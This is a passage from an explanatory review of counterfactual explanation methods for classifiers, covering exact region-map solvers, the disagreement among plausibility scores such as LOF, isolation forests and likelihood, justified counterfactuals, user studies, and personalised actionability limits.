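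Larger forests mostly increase the building time. With 1,000 trees of depth 10 on the breast cancer data, building took 6,633 seconds, but each lookup took only 34 milliseconds. On FICO, where all the features are categorical or binary, a forest of that size took 11 seconds to build and 7 milliseconds per lookup. The heuristic EECE needed 8,011 seconds of preparation and 6.7 seconds per answer on the same forest, and its counterfactuals were 20% further away than necessary.

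### Building only part of the map

To shorten the building time, Khouna and colleagues stop after a fixed number of regions. The method adds up the lowest score that each tree can give within a region, and if the total is high enough for approval, it records the whole region as approved. In the loan example, an income above 40 guarantees 0.7 from Tree 1 and at least 0.3 from Tree 2, so the region is approved whatever the debt. For incomes up to 40, the total ranges from 0.5 to 1.0, so the method has to split that region further.

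If building stops before that split, the applicant's own region is unresolved. The best known counterfactual is 0.6 away, but a closer one could exist at any distance down to 0, so the gap is 0.6. Splitting the region at a debt of 15 closes the gap. Every point in the part with higher debts is certain to be refused, and the other part is at least 1.0 away, so 0.6 is proven optimal even if that second part stays unresolved.

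With a limit of one million regions, the building time for the largest breast cancer forest fell from 6,633 seconds to 180, and every answer on all five datasets still came with a proof. With a limit of only 10,000 regions, however, at most 1% of answers on the diabetes data had a proof, and the counterfactuals were 1.7 to 1.8 times as far away as necessary. Raising the limit to 100,000 increased the share with a proof to between 43% and 67%. The right limit depends on the forest, so a user has to find it by trial and error, but the reported gap shows when it is too low.

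The method has been tested on only five datasets, each with at most ten features before encoding. The number of regions grows exponentially in the worst case, so the spam data, with 57 numerical features, would be a much harder test. The map must be rebuilt whenever the lender retrains its model. It applies only to classifiers whose decision is constant within rectangular regions, which excludes ordinary neural networks.

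Khouna and colleagues describe how to add rules about what people can change and about plausibility, but did not test either. A user can fix a feature by giving any change to it a prohibitively large penalty during the lookup. Plausibility is harder, because removing implausible regions in advance works only if each region is either entirely plausible or entirely implausible. An isolation forest's score is also constant within rectangles, but its random thresholds would cut the regions into many more pieces. The local outlier factor varies within a region, so the closest point can fail a limit that another point in the region meets. In the loan example, a 1-LOF limit of 1.2 rules out (35, 15), the point the map would return, but allows (36, 15) in the same region.

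## Whether the plausibility scores measure realism

An exact solver proves that its counterfactual is the closest one that passes a chosen plausibility score, but not that the score correctly identifies which cases could occur. A flawed score may even do more damage with a better optimiser, because an exact solver considers every case that passes, including those that pass by mistake, and returns the one closest to the factual. The closest counterfactuals for random forests often failed after retraining for a similar reason, though the errors there were in the classifier.

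Researchers do not agree on which score to use. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* (Dutta, Long and colleagues, 2022) and *CONFEX* (2025) use the local outlier factor (LOF), while *RecourseBench* (2026) uses the average distance to the nearest training points. LOF results can also be reported on scales that run in opposite directions. A higher LOF is worse, but Dutta and colleagues average the output of a standard LOF detector, which is +1 for a normal point and −1 for an outlier, so a higher average is better.

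### Four scores on one small case

Suppose nine past applicants differ only in income. Six earn 50, 51, 52, 53, 54 and 55 thousand, and the other three earn 80, 90 and 100 thousand. The table gives scores for four possible counterfactuals. The isolation depth is the average over many random trees built on all nine applicants. The likelihood comes from two bell curves, one fitted to each group and weighted by the group's size.

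| Income | Distance to nearest applicant (lower is better) | 1-LOF (lower is better) | Isolation depth (higher is better) | Likelihood, in thousandths (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 3 | 3 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| 67 | 12 | 12 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| 85 | 5 | 1 | 2.8 | 13.5 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 6.6 |

Distance to the nearest applicant favours 101 because one person earns 100, however unusual that person is. LOF compares a point's isolation with its neighbours' isolation, so it rates 85 and 101 as perfectly normal but penalises 58, because its neighbours are close together. Němeček and colleagues object that LOF also depends on the size of the dataset. If the lower group had people at every half thousand, the 1-LOF of 58 would double to 6, although an income of 58 would be no less realistic.

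An income of 85 does better on likelihood, but an income in the middle of the lower group scores more than ten times as high, because that group is larger and its incomes vary less. The median likelihood among applicants is 0.053, and no income near the upper group scores above 0.017. A threshold at the median, like the one in LiCE, would therefore reject all three higher earners, even though they are real people. In *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations*, Asemota and Hooker (2024) warn of the same effect when a model includes ethnicity. The data may be densest around the majority, which leads to worse explanations for minorities.

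The isolation forest gives the strangest result, rating an income of 67, which is far from everyone, as more plausible than 85. One early split usually separates the two groups and places an income in the gap with one of them. If that is the lower group, the tree needs several more splits to isolate the income, as it would for a real member at the group's edge.

Suppose the lender approves incomes above 60 and refuses an applicant who earns 55. The modeller requires counterfactuals to have an average isolation depth of at least 3. An exact solver returns an income of 61, with a depth of 3.5, and proves that it is the closest plausible counterfactual. But nobody in the data earns between 55 and 80, and the three people the lender would approve all fail the depth requirement. A method that returns only real cases would suggest 80, which is much further away but is an income that someone has.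 Fitting the forest only to the approved applicants, as Parmentier and Vidal do, would not help, because it would then give 61 and 80 the same score.

This example is extreme, and the practical effect may be smaller. De Oliveira and colleagues judged P²CE's answers with a variant of isolation forest, which they fitted to separate data and set to label 5% of that data as outliers. Across six combinations of dataset and model, it flagged 1% to 11% of the answers that P²CE's own filter had passed, and 5% or less in four of the six. It flagged 4% to 58% of MAPOCAM's answers. Answers that passed P²CE's filter therefore usually passed the second detector too, but two kinds of isolation forest may miss the same unrealistic answers.

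### Connection to real examples

A counterfactual can also be unrealistic because the data do not support the classifier's decision at that point. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (*The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, 2019) call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without crossing the classifier's decision boundary. For example, they say that an explanation unconnected to any existing medical case would be useless to a physician, or even dangerous.

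In the income example, suppose a quirk in one tree makes the lender approve an income of 57 as well as incomes above 60. An income of 57 is unjustified, because any path from it to a real approved applicant passes through incomes that the lender refuses. An income of 61 is justified, because the lender approves every income from there to 80. But 57 is 2 away from the nearest real applicant and 61 is 6 away, so a score based on distance to the data rates 57 as more plausible. Kanamori and colleagues call connectedness incomparable with the criterion in DACE, and this example shows why neither implies the other. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) likewise treats closeness, connectedness and stability as separate requirements.

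Laugel and colleagues estimated how common unjustified counterfactuals are by sampling many points around each case, out to the nearest correctly classified example of another class. They linked sampled points of that class that lay close together, then checked whether each linked group reached a training example, widening the search when necessary. Between 29% and 81% of cases had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby, across random forests of 200 trees on four datasets and a support vector machine on one of them.

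A method will not necessarily return an unjustified counterfactual just because one is nearby. Laugel and colleagues ran three heuristics on the riskiest cases, where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Between 63% and 100% of the answers were justified, and on the two real-world datasets, housing and criminal recidivism, at least 84% were. They did not test an exact solver. A solver that minimises only distance would return an unjustified counterfactual whenever one is closest, and the heuristics may have avoided some by stopping further away.

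The risk of unjustified counterfactuals depends on the classifier. Logistic regression has none, because its boundary is flat and each class forms a single region. For more complicated models, the sampling test suits data with few features, since the number of points needed to fill the space grows quickly with the number of features.

### A test against known probabilities

Nobody can check a likelihood score directly on real data, because the true probability of each case is unknown. Němeček and colleagues therefore used eight Bayesian networks with 4 to 223 variables. For each one, they trained a sum-product network (SPN) on 10,000 sampled cases, then compared its log-likelihoods for 1,000 new cases with the true log-probabilities. They repeated this five times and kept the best SPN.

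The correlation was between 0.95 and 0.996 for the seven smaller networks and 0.79 for the largest, so an SPN can rank ordinary cases well. But the 1,000 test cases were random samples, whereas a solver searches for cases that are close to the factual and just likely enough to pass. The SPN may be less accurate on those cases.

They also checked the counterfactuals themselves on the three networks they had used to time LiCE, which have 8, 37 and 76 variables. The table shows the averages for the largest, where the SPN had a correlation of 0.96 on random samples. FACE is again the version that connects each point to its nearest neighbours.

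| Method | Log-likelihood estimated by the SPN | True probability (× 10⁻⁴) | Distance | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-CHVAE | −7.38 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 55.8% |
| FACE | −8.59 | 15 | 7.0 | 55.8% |
| PROPLACE | −8.20 | 3.2 | 7.1 | 55.8% |
| Integer programme without likelihood | −10.86 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 100% |
| LiCE, median threshold | −7.77 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 100% |
| LiCE, likelihood in the cost | −9.93 | 13 | 2.5 | 100% |

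LiCE with a median threshold beat FACE on the estimated log-likelihood, but its average true probability was about a third of FACE's. The solver seems to be exploiting errors in the estimate. However, FACE solved only 55.8% of the cases, so the averages again cover different cases.

The two columns also average different things. Suppose one method returns two counterfactuals with probabilities of 0.003 and 0.000001, and another returns two with a probability of 0.0005 each. The first method has three times the average probability but a lower average log-probability (−9.8 versus −7.6). FACE's log-likelihoods varied much more than LiCE's (a standard deviation of 3.2 versus 1.2), so the order of the two methods could reverse between the columns even if the SPN were perfect.

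Rankings avoid this problem. Němeček and colleagues ranked the methods on each case by true probability, placing any method that found no counterfactual last. LiCE with the median threshold had the best average rank on all three networks. When they compared the methods only on cases that every method had solved, the same version of LiCE still ranked first on the two smaller networks, though not by a statistically significant margin. On the 76-variable network, their exact methods ranked poorly in this comparison.

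"Counterfactual Explanations That Fit the Data" suggests that 10,000 samples were too few to train a good SPN for a network of this size. If so, a correlation of 0.96 on random samples was not enough to show that an optimiser could rely on the score. FACE also has an advantage in this test because it returns only training cases, which the true network generated, so it cannot return impossible combinations that the SPN mistakenly rates as likely.

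A person may also have to move much further to become typical. On the 76-variable network, the median threshold tripled the distance compared with the programme without likelihood. Adding likelihood to the objective instead barely changed the distance and gave a higher average true probability than the threshold did. But results varied widely between cases, so this is weak evidence that adding likelihood to the objective works better than a threshold.

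### Whether people prefer plausible counterfactuals

User studies could show whether these scores capture something that people value. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) designed a game in which players try to make a pack of aliens grow by feeding it the right combination of five plants. After every second round, players saw a counterfactual showing a better choice. One group saw the closest counterfactual, and the other saw a "plausible" one taken from the training data.

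Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible counterfactuals to help more, but among the 74 players whose data they kept, the group that saw the closest counterfactuals had significantly larger packs in the last two of the twelve rounds. The groups did not differ in how useful or understandable they found the explanations. The researchers suggest that people find a counterfactual plausible when it is similar to what happened, whereas the computational definition depends on the data.

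This result is often relevant to closeness but is little evidence about realism. The players did not know what aliens normally eat, so they could not recognise a realistic diet. The training data were also a random sample from a set in which every combination of plants was equally common. A case in the sample was therefore no more typical than one outside it, and the restriction made counterfactuals more distant without making them more representative. Němeček and colleagues cite the study as evidence that users prefer similarity to plausibility, but it measured learning, and the players' ratings showed no preference.

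Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, tested the scores more directly. They asked 167 people to judge whether 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease were accurate, understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. On average, about 24 people rated each counterfactual. They then combined the five ratings and compared them with seven automated measures.

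The average distance to the five nearest training points had almost no correlation with the combined rating (below 0.1 in either direction). Only the trust score correlated significantly with the rating, at 0.31. This score divides the distance to the nearest examples of any other class by the distance to the nearest examples of the desired class. It therefore measures whether a counterfactual is clearly on the side of the desired class, as well as whether it is near the data.

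Results also differed between topics. For mushrooms, several measures, including the number of changes and the distance to the data, correlated with people's ratings at between −0.38 and −0.64, but for heart disease none correlated significantly. Liedeker and colleagues interpret the mushroom results as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. The direction is uncertain, because 1 was the most favourable answer on their scale and they do not mention reversing it before the analysis.

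The study could have missed a real relationship for two reasons. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per topic, it could reliably detect only strong correlations, of about 0.5 or more. All the counterfactuals also came from one method that already steers towards typical examples of the desired class. If none of them was very unrealistic, the participants had little chance to penalise unrealistic ones. The study gives good reason to doubt that small differences in a plausibility score matter to people, but it does not show that they would accept absurd counterfactuals.

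Other studies suggest that closeness is not a reliable guide to people's preferences either. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) showed 20 people pairs of ways to reverse a loan refusal. The participants chose the closer option 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The researchers used only pairs in which the ordinary distance disagreed with a version weighted by their own view of how hard each change is, so the pairs were not typical. In *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024), participants preferred more distant counterfactuals because they saw them as more detailed plans of action.

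### Common in the data or reachable by this person

Participants in the loan study gave reasons that none of the scores captures. One would rather move from a private-sector job to a government one than ask for a smaller loan. Another ranked education as easier to change than type of employment, while a third ranked education as the hardest to change. These preferences concern the change from the person's current situation, whereas LOF, isolation depth and likelihood depend only on the counterfactual itself.

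Asemota and Hooker distinguish between a plausible counterfactual, which respects the limits of reality, and an achievable one, which the person in question can reach. Surgeons with high salaries and ten years' experience are common in the data, but a nurse who needs a loan next month cannot become one. Density shows that somebody could be in that position, but not that the applicant could reach it, which advice requires.

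DACE partly addresses this with the Mahalanobis distance, which scores the change itself. But it estimates which changes are normal from differences between people at one moment. Asemota and Hooker use records of the same people at two points in time instead. They calculate how each person's features changed, then score a counterfactual by its average distance from the s most similar changes:

L(x, x′) = (1/s) Σᵢ ‖(x′ − x) − Dᵢ‖

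Here Dᵢ is one person's observed change, and the sum runs over the s closest changes. Suppose three past applicants changed their income and debt over a year by (+2, −3), (+3, −1) and (+1, −5). With s = 1 and the usual scaling, the original counterfactual of raising income by 6 scores 0.5, because the nearest observed change is (+3, −1). Reducing debt by 5 scores 0.1, because one applicant's change was (+1, −5). The measure also detects contradictory changes, such as a new profession and a longer time in the current job.

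Past changes are still an imperfect guide. The records do not show which changes people made deliberately, and a debt may have fallen because a relative paid it off. People who act on advice may also change differently from people who received none. Many lenders will not have repeated records for the same applicants, particularly those they refused.

Causal effects can also make a common combination of features hard to reach. Suppose longer working hours damage health, but healthy people are more likely to work long hours. The data then contain many people with long hours and good health, so that combination gets a high likelihood score. But an applicant who starts working longer hours may become less healthy, and so fail to reach the state the counterfactual describes.

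A mixed-integer programme can include such effects if someone knows them. Němeček and colleagues write the rule "if hours rise, health must fall" with one binary variable r. For features scaled from 0 to 1, let u and l be the rise and fall in each:

r ≥ u(hours) − l(hours)
l(health) ≥ εr
u(health) ≤ 1 − r

If hours rise, r must be 1, so health must fall by at least the small constant ε. The rule fixes the direction of the effect but not its size. If the objective penalises changes in health, minimising it favours a fall of exactly ε, however many extra hours the applicant works. The causal constraints of Maragno and colleagues avoid this by also estimating the size, but the result then depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

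A very likely counterfactual may also be hard to achieve because it is far from the person's current situation and changes many features, as Němeček and colleagues acknowledge. A person with an unusual history may have an unusual but easy route to approval, and a strict likelihood threshold would replace it with a harder route that makes them more like the typical applicant.

Asking the person is the most direct way to find out what is reachable. After a longer study with 41 participants, Choudhury and colleagues proposed a two-stage model of how people choose. A person first rejects any counterfactual that changes a feature by more than they would accept, then picks the one with the lowest cost according to their own weights. The model predicted the participants' choices with 84% accuracy. An exact solver can apply both stages directly:

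minimise Σₖ wₖ |x′ₖ − xₖ|
subject to |x′ₖ − xₖ| ≤ αₖ for every feature k, and f(x′) = y′

The person's weights are wₖ, and αₖ is the largest change they would accept in feature k. In the original loan example, an applicant who can raise their income by at most 4 cannot reach 41, so the solver returns a debt of 15. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) similarly builds each user's limits and preferences into the search, but still treats plausibility as a separate requirement.

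Personal limits also have weaknesses. People may not know how hard a change will be, and they would have to answer many questions if the model has dozens of features. Asemota and Hooker add that when someone else, such as the lender, sets the limits, their biases can enter the explanation. A plausibility score can still catch unrealistic combinations that the limits allow by oversight, such as a higher credit limit with no open accounts, provided that it doesn't reject the unusual combinations that real people have.
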